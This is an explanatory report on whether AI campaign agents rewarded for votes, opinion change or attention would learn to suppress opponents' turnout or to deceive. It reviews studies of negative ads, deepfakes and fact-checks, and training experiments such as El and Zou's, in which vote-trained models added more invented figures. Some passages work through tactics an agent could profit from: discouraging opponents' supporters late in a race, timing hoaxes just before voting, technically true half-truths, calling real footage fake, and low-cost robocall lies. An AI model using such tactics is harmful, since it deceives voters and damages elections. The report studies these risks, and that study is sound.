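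Later research has mostly gone against that conclusion. By 2006 Lau and colleagues had found 57 tests of whether negative campaigning lowers turnout. For the 21 that measured whether people intended to vote, the corrected average effect size was −0.02, with a typical error of 0.02. For the 36 that measured whether they actually voted, it was +0.03, with a typical error of 0.01. The average across all 57 was 0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero. On the rough conversion used earlier, 0.03 is about 1.5 percentage points of extra turnout, but this would include both candidates' supporters. Arceneaux and Nickerson found no difference in turnout between positive and negative messages in their two field experiments.

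The press was slow to notice these findings. Lau and colleagues cite Deborah Brooks, who counted 186 newspaper and magazine articles from 2000 to 2005 that linked negative ads to turnout. Of these, 65% concluded that the ads lower turnout and 6% that they might raise it.

Some people who say an ad has put them off voting will vote anyway. An agent that learns from surveys could therefore overestimate how many people its ads keep at home.

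### Attacks on a choice already made

An average near zero could also mean that attacks bring some voters out and keep others at home. Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argues that an attack can make a person less likely to vote only if it comes after they have picked a candidate and criticizes that candidate.

An attack on Hale may help a voter who can't choose between Hale and Marsh, because it gives them a reason to prefer Marsh, and people with a preference have more reason to vote. For a voter who settled on Hale a month ago, the attack only raises doubt. That voter may still not want Marsh, and can avoid choosing again by staying home.

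Krupnikov found support for this in data on the 2004 presidential campaign and on the elections from 1976 to 2000. Nobody had randomized when those voters saw attacks, so people who saw many late attacks may have differed in other ways. Her follow-up, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, adds experiments and shows in the same data that attacks can raise turnout at one time and lower it at another.

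If she is right, even an ad shown to everyone can have a one-sided effect. When Marsh attacks Hale in late October, only Hale's committed supporters meet both conditions. Hale's attacks have the same effect on Marsh's supporters, and if the two campaigns are equally active, the losses roughly cancel. Late attacks would then mainly help the side that runs more of them.

Under this theory, an agent's tactics could also change during a race. Kalla and Broockman found that late campaigning in a general election converts almost nobody. But late attacks might still keep voters who have made up their minds at home. An agent scored on its candidate's margin could therefore try to convert voters in the summer, then try to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting in the fall. Early voting limits this tactic because attacks can't stop supporters who have already mailed their ballots.

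### Who votes

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, looked for one-sided effects in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. US campaigns buy most television ads by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Two similar counties in the same state can therefore see very different numbers of ads if a market border happens to separate them.

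Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbors and found that the total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout. But when people saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a percentage point.

To find out why, they examined the voting records of registered Democrats and Republicans living close to market borders in 2008 and 2012. For every ten extra ads per person favoring one party, that party's turnout rose by about 0.8 points relative to the other's, with estimates ranging from 0.4 to 1.2. They then worked out how much of the change in the margin this could explain:

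change in margin ≈ (2π − 1) × *s* × change in the turnout gap,

where π is the share of partisans who vote for their own party and *s* is each party's share of the population. If 90% are loyal and each party has a third of the population, the change in margin is 0.8 × 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.21 points. The effect they measured for ten ads was 0.165 points, so changes in who voted could explain all of it.

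A wider turnout gap is weaker evidence for demobilization than it first appears, because the gap can widen when one side's supporters come out or when the other side's stay home. Estimates of the effect on the side that stays home varied a good deal with the method. Spenkuch and Toniatti suggest that negative ads may discourage people from voting, but they call this speculative, and their estimates separating negative ads from positive ones were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

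Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) dispute the whole mechanism. *The effect of television advertising in United States elections* also uses borders between television markets, and covers races from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. They concluded that ads work mainly by persuading people, not by getting partisans to vote.

The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it chose at random who would see the ads. The program ran 536 different ads, mostly attacking Donald Trump at first and later mixing attacks with praise for Joe Biden. The average person it reached had 754 chances to see an ad. A statistical model had scored each voter's likely support for Trump from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared voters who scored 30 to 40 ("Biden leaners") with voters who scored 60 to 70 ("Trump leaners").

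| Group | Change in turnout (points) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 million voters | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Biden leaners | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trump leaners | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The gap is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall among Trump leaners is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that ads change who votes than that they keep anyone at home. The researchers added the split by Trump support to their plan after seeing data on early voting, though before seeing final turnout. They had a good reason, because party registration was missing for 72% of the voters, but the late change makes a borderline result a little less convincing.

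Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the split from the original data, then reanalyzed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people who respond differently. The reanalysis gave larger effects on average and in nearly every group. They attribute the difference to the method and don't think it casts doubt on the original findings.

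Even if the effects are real, they were expensive. The campaign spent about $2.68 for each person it tried to reach. Suppose it targeted a million people, half of them Biden leaners and half Trump leaners, and a score of 35 meant a 35% chance of backing Trump. The ads would bring out 2,000 more Biden leaners, for a net gain of 600 votes for Biden, and keep home 1,500 Trump leaners, for a net gain of 450. Those 1,050 votes would cost $2.68 million, or about $2,500 each, not counting any effect from ads changing people's minds.

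Getting supporters to the polls is much cheaper than keeping opponents' voters at home. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite experimental estimates of $30 to $50 per vote for canvassing or volunteer phone calls, and $100 to $200 for mail or good commercial phone banks. An agent that compared costs would spend its money on turning out its own supporters.

Attacks might also affect partisans and independents differently. In nine studies that Lau and colleagues could compare, negative campaigns seemed to rouse partisans and discourage independents from voting. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, even with a test for an effect in only one direction. The Monkey Cage guessed in *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?* (2012) that any such effect was marginal. Wattenberg and Brians had found the reverse in their 1992 survey, where independents who remembered attacks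 were especially likely to vote. In 1999, Kim Fridkin Kahn and Patrick Kenney offered a way to reconcile such findings. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they found that fair criticism makes independents more likely to vote and mudslinging makes them less likely to.

Researchers are still studying whether keeping opponents' voters at home helps a candidate. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a survey experiment on this during Virginia's 2025 race for governor. If attacks discourage independents from voting more than loyal partisans, they would help whichever candidate relies more on partisans. An agent working for a candidate who needs independents would then learn to avoid attacking.

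### Attempts to discourage particular voters

Some campaigns have tried to lower turnout on purpose. In October 2016 Bloomberg Businessweek quoted a senior Trump campaign official who said the campaign had three "voter suppression operations" under way, aimed at young women, idealistic white liberals and African Americans. In one message, the campaign reminded Black voters that Hillary Clinton had used the term "super predators" in 1996 when talking about young gang members. The message met both of Krupnikov's conditions because it reached mostly Clinton supporters late in the race and criticized Clinton.

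In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained the campaign's database and reported that the campaign had sorted voters in 16 states into groups, including one labeled "Deterrence" that contained 3.5 million Black Americans. Brad Parscale, who ran the campaign's digital advertising, had earlier said he was nearly certain that it ran no ads targeting African Americans.

Black turnout fell from about 67% in 2012 to 60% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau. But Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and Black turnout in 2016 was about the same as in 2004, before he first ran. Nobody randomized the ads, so their effect is unknown. If they had reached all 3.5 million people and lowered turnout by the 0.3 percentage points estimated for Trump leaners in 2020, about 10,500 people would have stayed home across the 16 states. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which decided the election,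 by about 78,000 votes in total. Based on their own results, Aggarwal and colleagues also call it implausible that Russia's Facebook ads in 2016, which cost about $150,000, changed turnout enough to affect the outcome.

The best-known case involving AI was in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a synthetic copy of Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The call was also deceptive, because voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted to arranging the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about it.

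The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyer had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it.

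The call can't have changed who won, because state officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made and Biden won by more than 50,000 write-in votes. Nobody knows how many people it kept at home, because nobody had set aside a random group of voters who didn't get the call for comparison.

### What an agent could learn from turnout records

Researchers are unlikely to run an experiment that tries to stop people from voting, because few universities would allow it. A campaign agent could run one with public data. US states record whether each registered person voted, though not for whom, so the agent can use actual turnout to score its results.

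Final turnout records arrive after the election, too late to help in the same race. Many states publish lists of early voters during voting, and an agent could use those to revise its messages within days. But early votes are a flawed proxy for total turnout. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, the ads shifted early voting 1.0 point toward Biden and in-person voting 0.3 points toward Trump. An agent scored on early votes would have overstated the overall shift of 0.7 points by more than 40%.

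Measuring small effects also requires many people. To measure a 0.3-point fall in turnout with a typical error half that size, an agent would need about 220,000 of the opponent's supporters in each of two groups. A national party or a company that combined data from hundreds of clients could manage this. Marsh's agent, with only 20,000 of Hale's supporters in each group, would have a typical error of half a point, so it could reliably detect only effects several times larger than those in the 2020 experiment.

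The agent might instead look for small groups that react strongly, which an average would hide. If it divided 500,000 people into 100 groups and sent the message to half of each, the standard error of the estimated effect in each group would be about 1.4 points. Even if the message did nothing, chance would make turnout appear to fall by about 3.5 points in the group with the largest drop, an example of the winner's curse. Retesting that group would be difficult because many of its members would have voted by then. Even a real reaction may not recur in the next election.

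The agent would also have to know whom its targets support. If 35% of the people it keeps at home would have voted for its own candidate, it loses 70% of the benefit, because each of them cancels out one opposing voter kept at home. Party registration helps in states that record it, as do text conversations in which voters say whom they prefer.

An agent with national data could probably find some one-sided effects on turnout that don't show up in published averages. With ordinary ads, it would usually find that bringing out its own supporters costs less than keeping opponents' voters at home. It would have even less to gain from keeping them at home in a country where voting is compulsory.

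Lies about voting itself could still pay, because automated calls cost so little. At two cents a call, a false message that kept home one in every 1,000 of the opponent's supporters would cost $20 a vote, less than canvassing. But to measure an effect that small, an agent would need about 2 million people in the group it called and as many in a comparison group, so it could keep making the calls without learning whether they worked.

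## Do false claims win votes, and what do they cost?

A misleading claim about a candidate can have four effects. When Marsh advertises that "Hale voted against school lunches", a viewer may believe it, think less of Hale, switch to Marsh, and turn against Marsh after learning that the ad was misleading. These effects don't always occur together. Some viewers will believe the ad and still vote for Hale because of her party, while others will doubt it but like her less anyway.

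Researchers know most about whether people believe false claims, because they can measure this by asking them. Fewer studies measure whether the claims change opinions of the target or voting plans, and hardly any measure votes. How much a lie hurts the liar is hardest to study, because it depends on who hears about the lie, when, and whether they care.

### When a lie beats the truth

A vote-maximizing agent would compare a false claim with the best true message it has. Let *G* be the points the false claim gains at first and *T* the points the true message gains. Let *q* be the share of voters who learn about the deception before they vote. Among those voters, a correction undoes a share *u* of the gain, and the liar loses a further *k* points as punishment. The false claim is the better choice if

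*G* − *q*(*uG* + *k*) > *T*.

Suppose Marsh's false claim gains him 2 points and his best true message gains 1.5. Among voters who hear a correction, he loses half of the gain from the false claim and another point as punishment for lying. If 30% of voters hear the correction, the lie gains a net 1.4 points, less than the true message. If only 10% hear it, the lie gains 1.8 points and the agent will choose it. If corrections change no votes, the lie gains the full 2 points however many people hear them.

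### Marine Le Pen's figures

The best-known test of how corrections affect voting plans took place in March 2017, a month before the first round of the French presidential election. For *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,480 people of voting age in five regions where the far right was strong and randomly divided them into four equal groups.

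One group read quotations from Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. In one, she said 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and concluded that they had come for money, because men fleeing persecution would not leave their families behind. A second group read the same quotations followed by official figures, including that 58% of migrants crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 were men. A third group read only the official figures, and a control group read nothing. The table gives differences from the control group in percentage points.

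| Outcome | Le Pen's claims | Claims, then official figures | Official figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | +13 | +7 | No clear effect |
| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration policy | +5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Intends to vote for Le Pen | +5 | +5 | No decrease |
| Intends to vote for Le Pen, among people who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants | +8 | +7 | +5 |

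Most people who saw the official figures learned them and trusted them more than Le Pen's. Yet the correction did not reduce her gain in voting intentions. Barrera and colleagues think this is mainly because all three texts made people think about immigration, one of Le Pen's strongest issues. Even the accurate figures raised her support among people who had initially overestimated unemployment among immigrants.

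This weakens the case that the falsehoods themselves won votes. In that group, the false claims gained Le Pen 8 points and the dry official figures gained her 5, so an honest message about immigration might have done nearly as well as a misleading one. Barrera and colleagues did not test an honest speech by Le Pen, and an agent choosing between true and false drafts would need that comparison.

The finding about corrections is also imprecise. With about 620 people in each group, a simple comparison of voting intentions has a typical error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that the correction undid half of Le Pen's gain. The researchers expect the effects to shrink with time and to be smaller for actual votes than for stated intentions.

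### False news and actual votes

*Does fake news affect voting behaviour?* (Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe, 2023) uses election results from Trentino-South Tyrol, a region of northern Italy where some people speak Italian, others speak German, and few are fluent in both. Before the 2018 general election, false stories about Italian politics circulated in Italian but not, as far as the researchers could find, in German. A voter's language therefore affected how many of these stories they were likely to see.

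The researchers counted each municipality's likes on Facebook pages that spread false news. People who already favored populist parties might have sought out those pages, so the researchers predicted each municipality's likes from its number of Italian speakers, using language shares from 1971. They then compared the predicted likes, rather than the raw counts, with the change in the populist vote between 2013 and 2018. Each extra predicted like was associated with 0.145 more populist votes, or about one vote for every seven likes, with a typical error of 0.015.

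That small error depends on the assumption that, without false news, populist support would have changed equally in Italian-speaking and German-speaking places. The researchers could not test this against a comparable earlier election, because the main populist parties of 2018 either did not exist in 2008 or were not yet populist. Italian speakers also heard more of the parties' ordinary campaigning in Italian, which could explain part of the difference. An earlier version of the study, by Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2019), reported a "negligible and non-significant" effect in the same region and election, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers analyze the data.

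Even on the later estimate, false news explains little of the growth in the populist vote. The estimate also covers stories from Facebook pages rather than candidates, so it doesn't measure what a candidate would lose by telling the same lies.

### What corrections change

Nathan Walter and colleagues combined 30 studies with nearly 21,000 participants in *Fact-Checking* (2020) and found that fact-checks made political beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker for campaign statements and for fact-checks that refuted only part of a claim.

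More accurate beliefs don't necessarily change votes. In a study published in full in 2020, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues corrected false statements that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. According to Barrera and colleagues, Trump's voters accepted the corrections but supported him as much as before. Briony Swire and colleagues also found that Trump's supporters kept their voting plans after learning that he had said something false. These people had already chosen their candidate, and undecided voters may be less forgiving. But in the French experiment, Le Pen gained among both people who had supported her and people who had not, with or without the correction.

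Corrections may work better when the falsehood accuses someone. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested this with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. The Polarization Research Lab cites a 2015 study by Kim Fridkin and colleagues as evidence that fact-checks counter misleading attack ads.

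The difference makes some sense, because a voter who learns that Hale never took a bribe has lost the reason to reject her, but one who learns that 58% of migrants are men, not 99%, may still want fewer migrants.

### Fake videos of opponents

But fact-checks don't always repair the damage from a fake video. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Americans saw either a real address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathize with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

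Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real videos, but they still thought less of the politicians afterward. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politicians. A fact-check made viewers doubt the video more but didn't restore the politician's reputation, and general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. Most of the harm had faded on its own by the end of the week.

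This supports Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that a fake can hurt its target without fooling anyone, but it conflicts with Dan's result. The results may differ because Dan's videos implied a scandal, which a journalist can show never happened, while the Pelosi video mostly left a bad impression. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different politicians and different fact-checks.

Warning people before they watch has a clearer but incomplete effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the second, participants watched what appeared to be a secretly filmed video of an invented local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely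 not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, more than a third as much. Even people who said they believed the warning relied on the video. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each, and participants knew almost nothing else about the official. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were given. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two separate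 experiments in which a warning also only partly reduced the influence of a fake accusation.

The bottom row of the table suggests that calling real footage fake could also deceive voters. When the researchers wrongly told people that the real recording was a deepfake, its guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without the warning. A guilty politician could therefore benefit from this tactic. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested it in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* and concluded that it may work. An agent defending its candidate could learn to use it against true attacks.

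It isn't clear that a deepfake does more harm than a simpler lie. In Dan's experiment, fake videos hurt the politician and text did not, but crude edits did as much damage as AI-made ones. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* describes a 443-person experiment for which a first-year student made deepfakes with easily available tools. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a deepfake from a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest, and one of the two invented stories had none.

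Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 people how they would vote on an invented ballot measure and found that a deepfake swayed opinion about as much as a real video, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If so, a deepfake's advantage for a campaign is that it can show an opponent doing something that was never filmed.

Nobody knows how many voters these videos fool outside experiments. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports an October poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. But voters can report only the fakes they later discovered, and some may have mistaken a real ad for a fake.

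### What the attacker pays

Labeling an attack ad as AI-made can hurt the attacker more than the target. Researchers at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads from invented candidates and labeled some of the ads as using AI. Scott Brennen, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that people rated attacker and target about equally when an attack ad had no label. With a label, viewers were more likely to think badly of the attacker than of the target, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

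The wording of the label mattered. One version did not mention AI explicitly, and many viewers took it to mean ordinary video editing.

This backlash is against the use of AI, not against lying. Campaigns & Elections reports in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* that a study by the foundation of the political consultants' association found that an AI disclaimer made viewers more skeptical even when the ad contained no AI content. A campaign would therefore face the same backlash for labeling an AI-made ad whether the ad was honest or dishonest, and would face none for an unlabeled lie written by hand. As with other backlash, the effect may also be weaker in real races than in tests with invented candidates.

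An AI label may not matter when a message argues for a policy and isn't tied to a candidate. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written arguments moved people's views of a policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about 1 point smaller when messages were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written, a difference that chance could easily explain.

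In the 2026 midterms, Talarico tried to make the attacks on him backfire. In an ad quoted in Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), he says that he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton might have done better to simply use Talarico's real quotes. Talarico won, but election results can't show what effect such ads had, so the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, claims too much. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat, but nobody can confirm that he was right, for the same reason.

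Politicians may fear being caught in a false claim more than the risk of losing votes justifies. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine US states, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that these legislators were less likely than others to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers or have someone publicly question their accuracy. Fact-checkers rate few state legislators, so the result is based on a small number of cases. It is evidence that politicians respond to the threat of exposure, but it doesn't show that exposure loses them votes.

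A legislator may avoid lying out of shame, caution or an exaggerated fear of voters, even if lies would win votes. But an AI agent that selects messages solely by their scores will avoid a lie only if getting caught lowers the score.

### Which lies would survive selection

If penalties are weak but not zero, an agent should favor misleading claims that are technically true, hard to check, or released too late for anyone to answer. Technically true claims lower *u* and *k* because a fact-checker can refute only part of the message. The other two kinds lower *q*, the share of voters who hear a correction in time.

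The evidence is strongest for technically true claims. Le Pen's remark about men was a statement about pictures she had seen, so nobody could prove it false. Barrera and colleagues consider such statements much more typical of politicians than outright lies, and say their results may not extend to outright lies. Paxton's deepfake of Talarico also started from real remarks, but FactCheck.org found that the video took some out of context and added phrases he had not said, Tech Times UK reports. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, as AI-made images or with real videos taken out of context. The claims were about the war in Ukraine and a missing airliner, and the real videos were more credible only on Ukraine.

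Evidence from online sharing in Italy before the 2018 election is more mixed. Cantarella and colleagues cite an analysis of the 100 online articles that drew the most engagement. Ten described real events but left out important facts or context, and only five were hoaxes. Yet one hoax, an invented story about a plan for electoral fraud in Sicily, was the second most shared article. An agent that chose articles for the attention they get could therefore still have chosen a hoax, even though misleading accounts of real events were more common.

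That hoax appeared the day before the vote, which fits the prediction about timing. The fading that Hameleers and colleagues found gives an agent a reason to wait even if nobody issues a correction. If a fake lowers its target's support by 2 points at first and the damage halves every two days, the loss on Election Day will be about 1.4 points for a fake released the day before, but less than 0.2 points for one released a week before. But late messages miss everyone who has already voted. True attacks fade too, so a preference for late attacks would not by itself show that an agent had learned to deceive.

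There is little direct evidence on whether hard-to-check claims win more votes. Even an easily checked claim could go unchallenged if a campaign agent sent it in private texts to a few thousand people, because reporters and opponents would be less likely to see it.

Some of the most prominent fakes of 2026 were released openly and early. The Republicans' Senate committee released its deepfake of Talarico in March, and Citizens for Sanity posted its six ads in June, which left reporters months to examine them. People chose that timing, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn. But campaigns may have released the fakes early because they expected exposure to do them little harm. If they were right, an agent could lie openly and wouldn't need careful half-truths.

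Whether an agent learned to lie openly or mislead carefully would therefore depend on how many votes a candidate loses when a false claim is exposed. Existing experiments are too small to measure this. A loss of one percentage point could decide a close race, but detecting it would take about 20,000 people in each group, and the French experiment had about 620 per group.

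## What AI systems learn when rewarded for votes, belief change or attention

Researchers have also trained AI systems to win simulated votes or change real people's opinions, then checked whether the systems' messages became less honest. None of these experiments used real ballots, so how well their results apply to campaigns depends on how closely each reward resembles a real vote.

### Training on simulated votes

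In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign statements. Each has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model received the biographies of 1,024 candidates for Congress and wrote two one-paragraph statements for each, with instructions to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both statements, wrote down their thoughts and each chose one statement.

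El and Zou then used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the statement that most voters turned down and trains the model to write more like the winner. It minimizes

*L* = −average of log π(*m* | *a*),

where *a* is the biography, *m* is the winning statement together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *m* when given *a*. Lowering *L* makes the winners more probable.

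The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the voters wrote. It minimizes

*L* − λ × average of [log π(*t*₁ | *a*, both statements) + … + log π(*t*₂₀ | *a*, both statements)],

where *t*₁ to *t*₂₀ are the 20 voters' written thoughts and λ is the weight on predicting them, which El and Zou set to 1. A voter's comments can praise a statement's opening and criticize its ending, while a vote only shows which statement won.

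The test used 1,024 new candidates. Simulated voters chose between a statement from the trained model and one from the same model before training. GPT-4o checked the statements for numbers that weren't in the candidate's biography, which El and Zou call disinformation, and for populist language such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

| Model | Votes won against the untrained version | Statements with added numbers | Statements with populist language |
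|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

In all four cases, the trained models won more votes, and they added numbers and used populist language more often. But the changes were small. El and Zou report a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen under rejection fine-tuning, which is about 13 more statements out of 1,024.

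El and Zou's abstract in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is also easy to misread because it combines results from two models. They write that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, but both increases come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, whose vote share rose by only 2.4 points. Combining the two models' results doesn't exaggerate the problem much, since Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%.

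Luck could explain any one of the increases in added numbers. With 1,024 statements in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between two rates near 6% by about one percentage point, and the increases were between 1.3 and 1.5 points. The paper's error figures don't account for this, because they measure how much GPT-4o's labels varied over three rounds of checking, not how much the statements might vary. Luck is less likely to explain all four increases, although they aren't fully independent because the two methods share a baseline for each model.

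If the increases are real, they could grow with repetition, because El and Zou ran only one round of selection and a campaign agent would run many. Suppose a share *p* of drafts contain an added number, and such a draft beats one without an added number with probability *w*. The share among the winners is then

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*,

because both drafts contain an added number with probability *p*², and exactly one does with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the trained model simply copies the mix among the winners, Qwen's rise from 5.70% to 6.97% implies that *w* is about 0.62. If *w* stayed there, ten rounds would raise the share to about 35%.

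### What the simulated election left out

The experiment provides little evidence about attacks, because the models had no opponent to attack. They were given only their own candidate's biography. Voters were told that two candidates were running, but both statements in each contest were about the same person. El and Zou did not measure negativity, though populist language can overlap with it. In one of their examples, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

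The measure of disinformation is also crude. It would count a true number that the model happened to know, but it would not count "Hale voted against school lunches", even if that were false, because the claim contains no number. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 18 of the 20 statements they checked for added numbers, which shows that GPT-4o applied the definition well but leaves open whether the definition captures deception.

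Whether disinformation rose also depended on how the simulated voters were described. In the main experiment they had short biographies, and some were film characters. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training won more votes this time, with gains of 4.0 to 7.1 points. Populist language rose by 19.3% on average, but invented figures did not become more common on average.

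El and Zou compared simulated audiences with people only in a sales version of the experiment, in which the models wrote product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% it won from simulated customers. This gives some support for using simulated audiences, but only 38 people made the choices, which covered 49 products, so the result is less certain than if all 925 choices had been independent. It also may not carry over to elections, because party loyalty can sway a vote but is unlikely to affect the choice of a phone case.

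Some broader evidence supports using simulated audiences. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. But those experiments covered many subjects, while a campaign has to rank ads for a single candidate, and the true effects of those ads may differ by half a point. Simulated voters may also overrate made-up figures, since real people, as El and Zou point out, can draw on outside knowledge and penalize a fabrication.

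The experiment also had no control for the effect of training itself. Any further training can change how a model writes, so some of the increase may be unrelated to votes. Researchers could check this by training one copy of the model on winning statements, one on losing statements and one on randomly chosen statements. If voters' preferences caused the increase, the copy trained on winning statements should add the most numbers and the copy trained on losing statements the fewest.

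El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's system rejected the election training job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Training on changes in people's opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, most of which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

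The researchers tested two ways of training for persuasion. In one, Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose which one the person saw. OpenAI's training service accepted the training job for this reward model, even though the conversations were political.

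The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect, which was 7.3 points without it. Imitation added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, the reward model added 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

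Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model did for Llama. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It was also more persuasive than instructions to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values. Across the eight instructions the researchers tested, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

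But the number of claims can explain only part of the gain. In the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model probably also selected for better claims, or for something about how the Llama models presented them.

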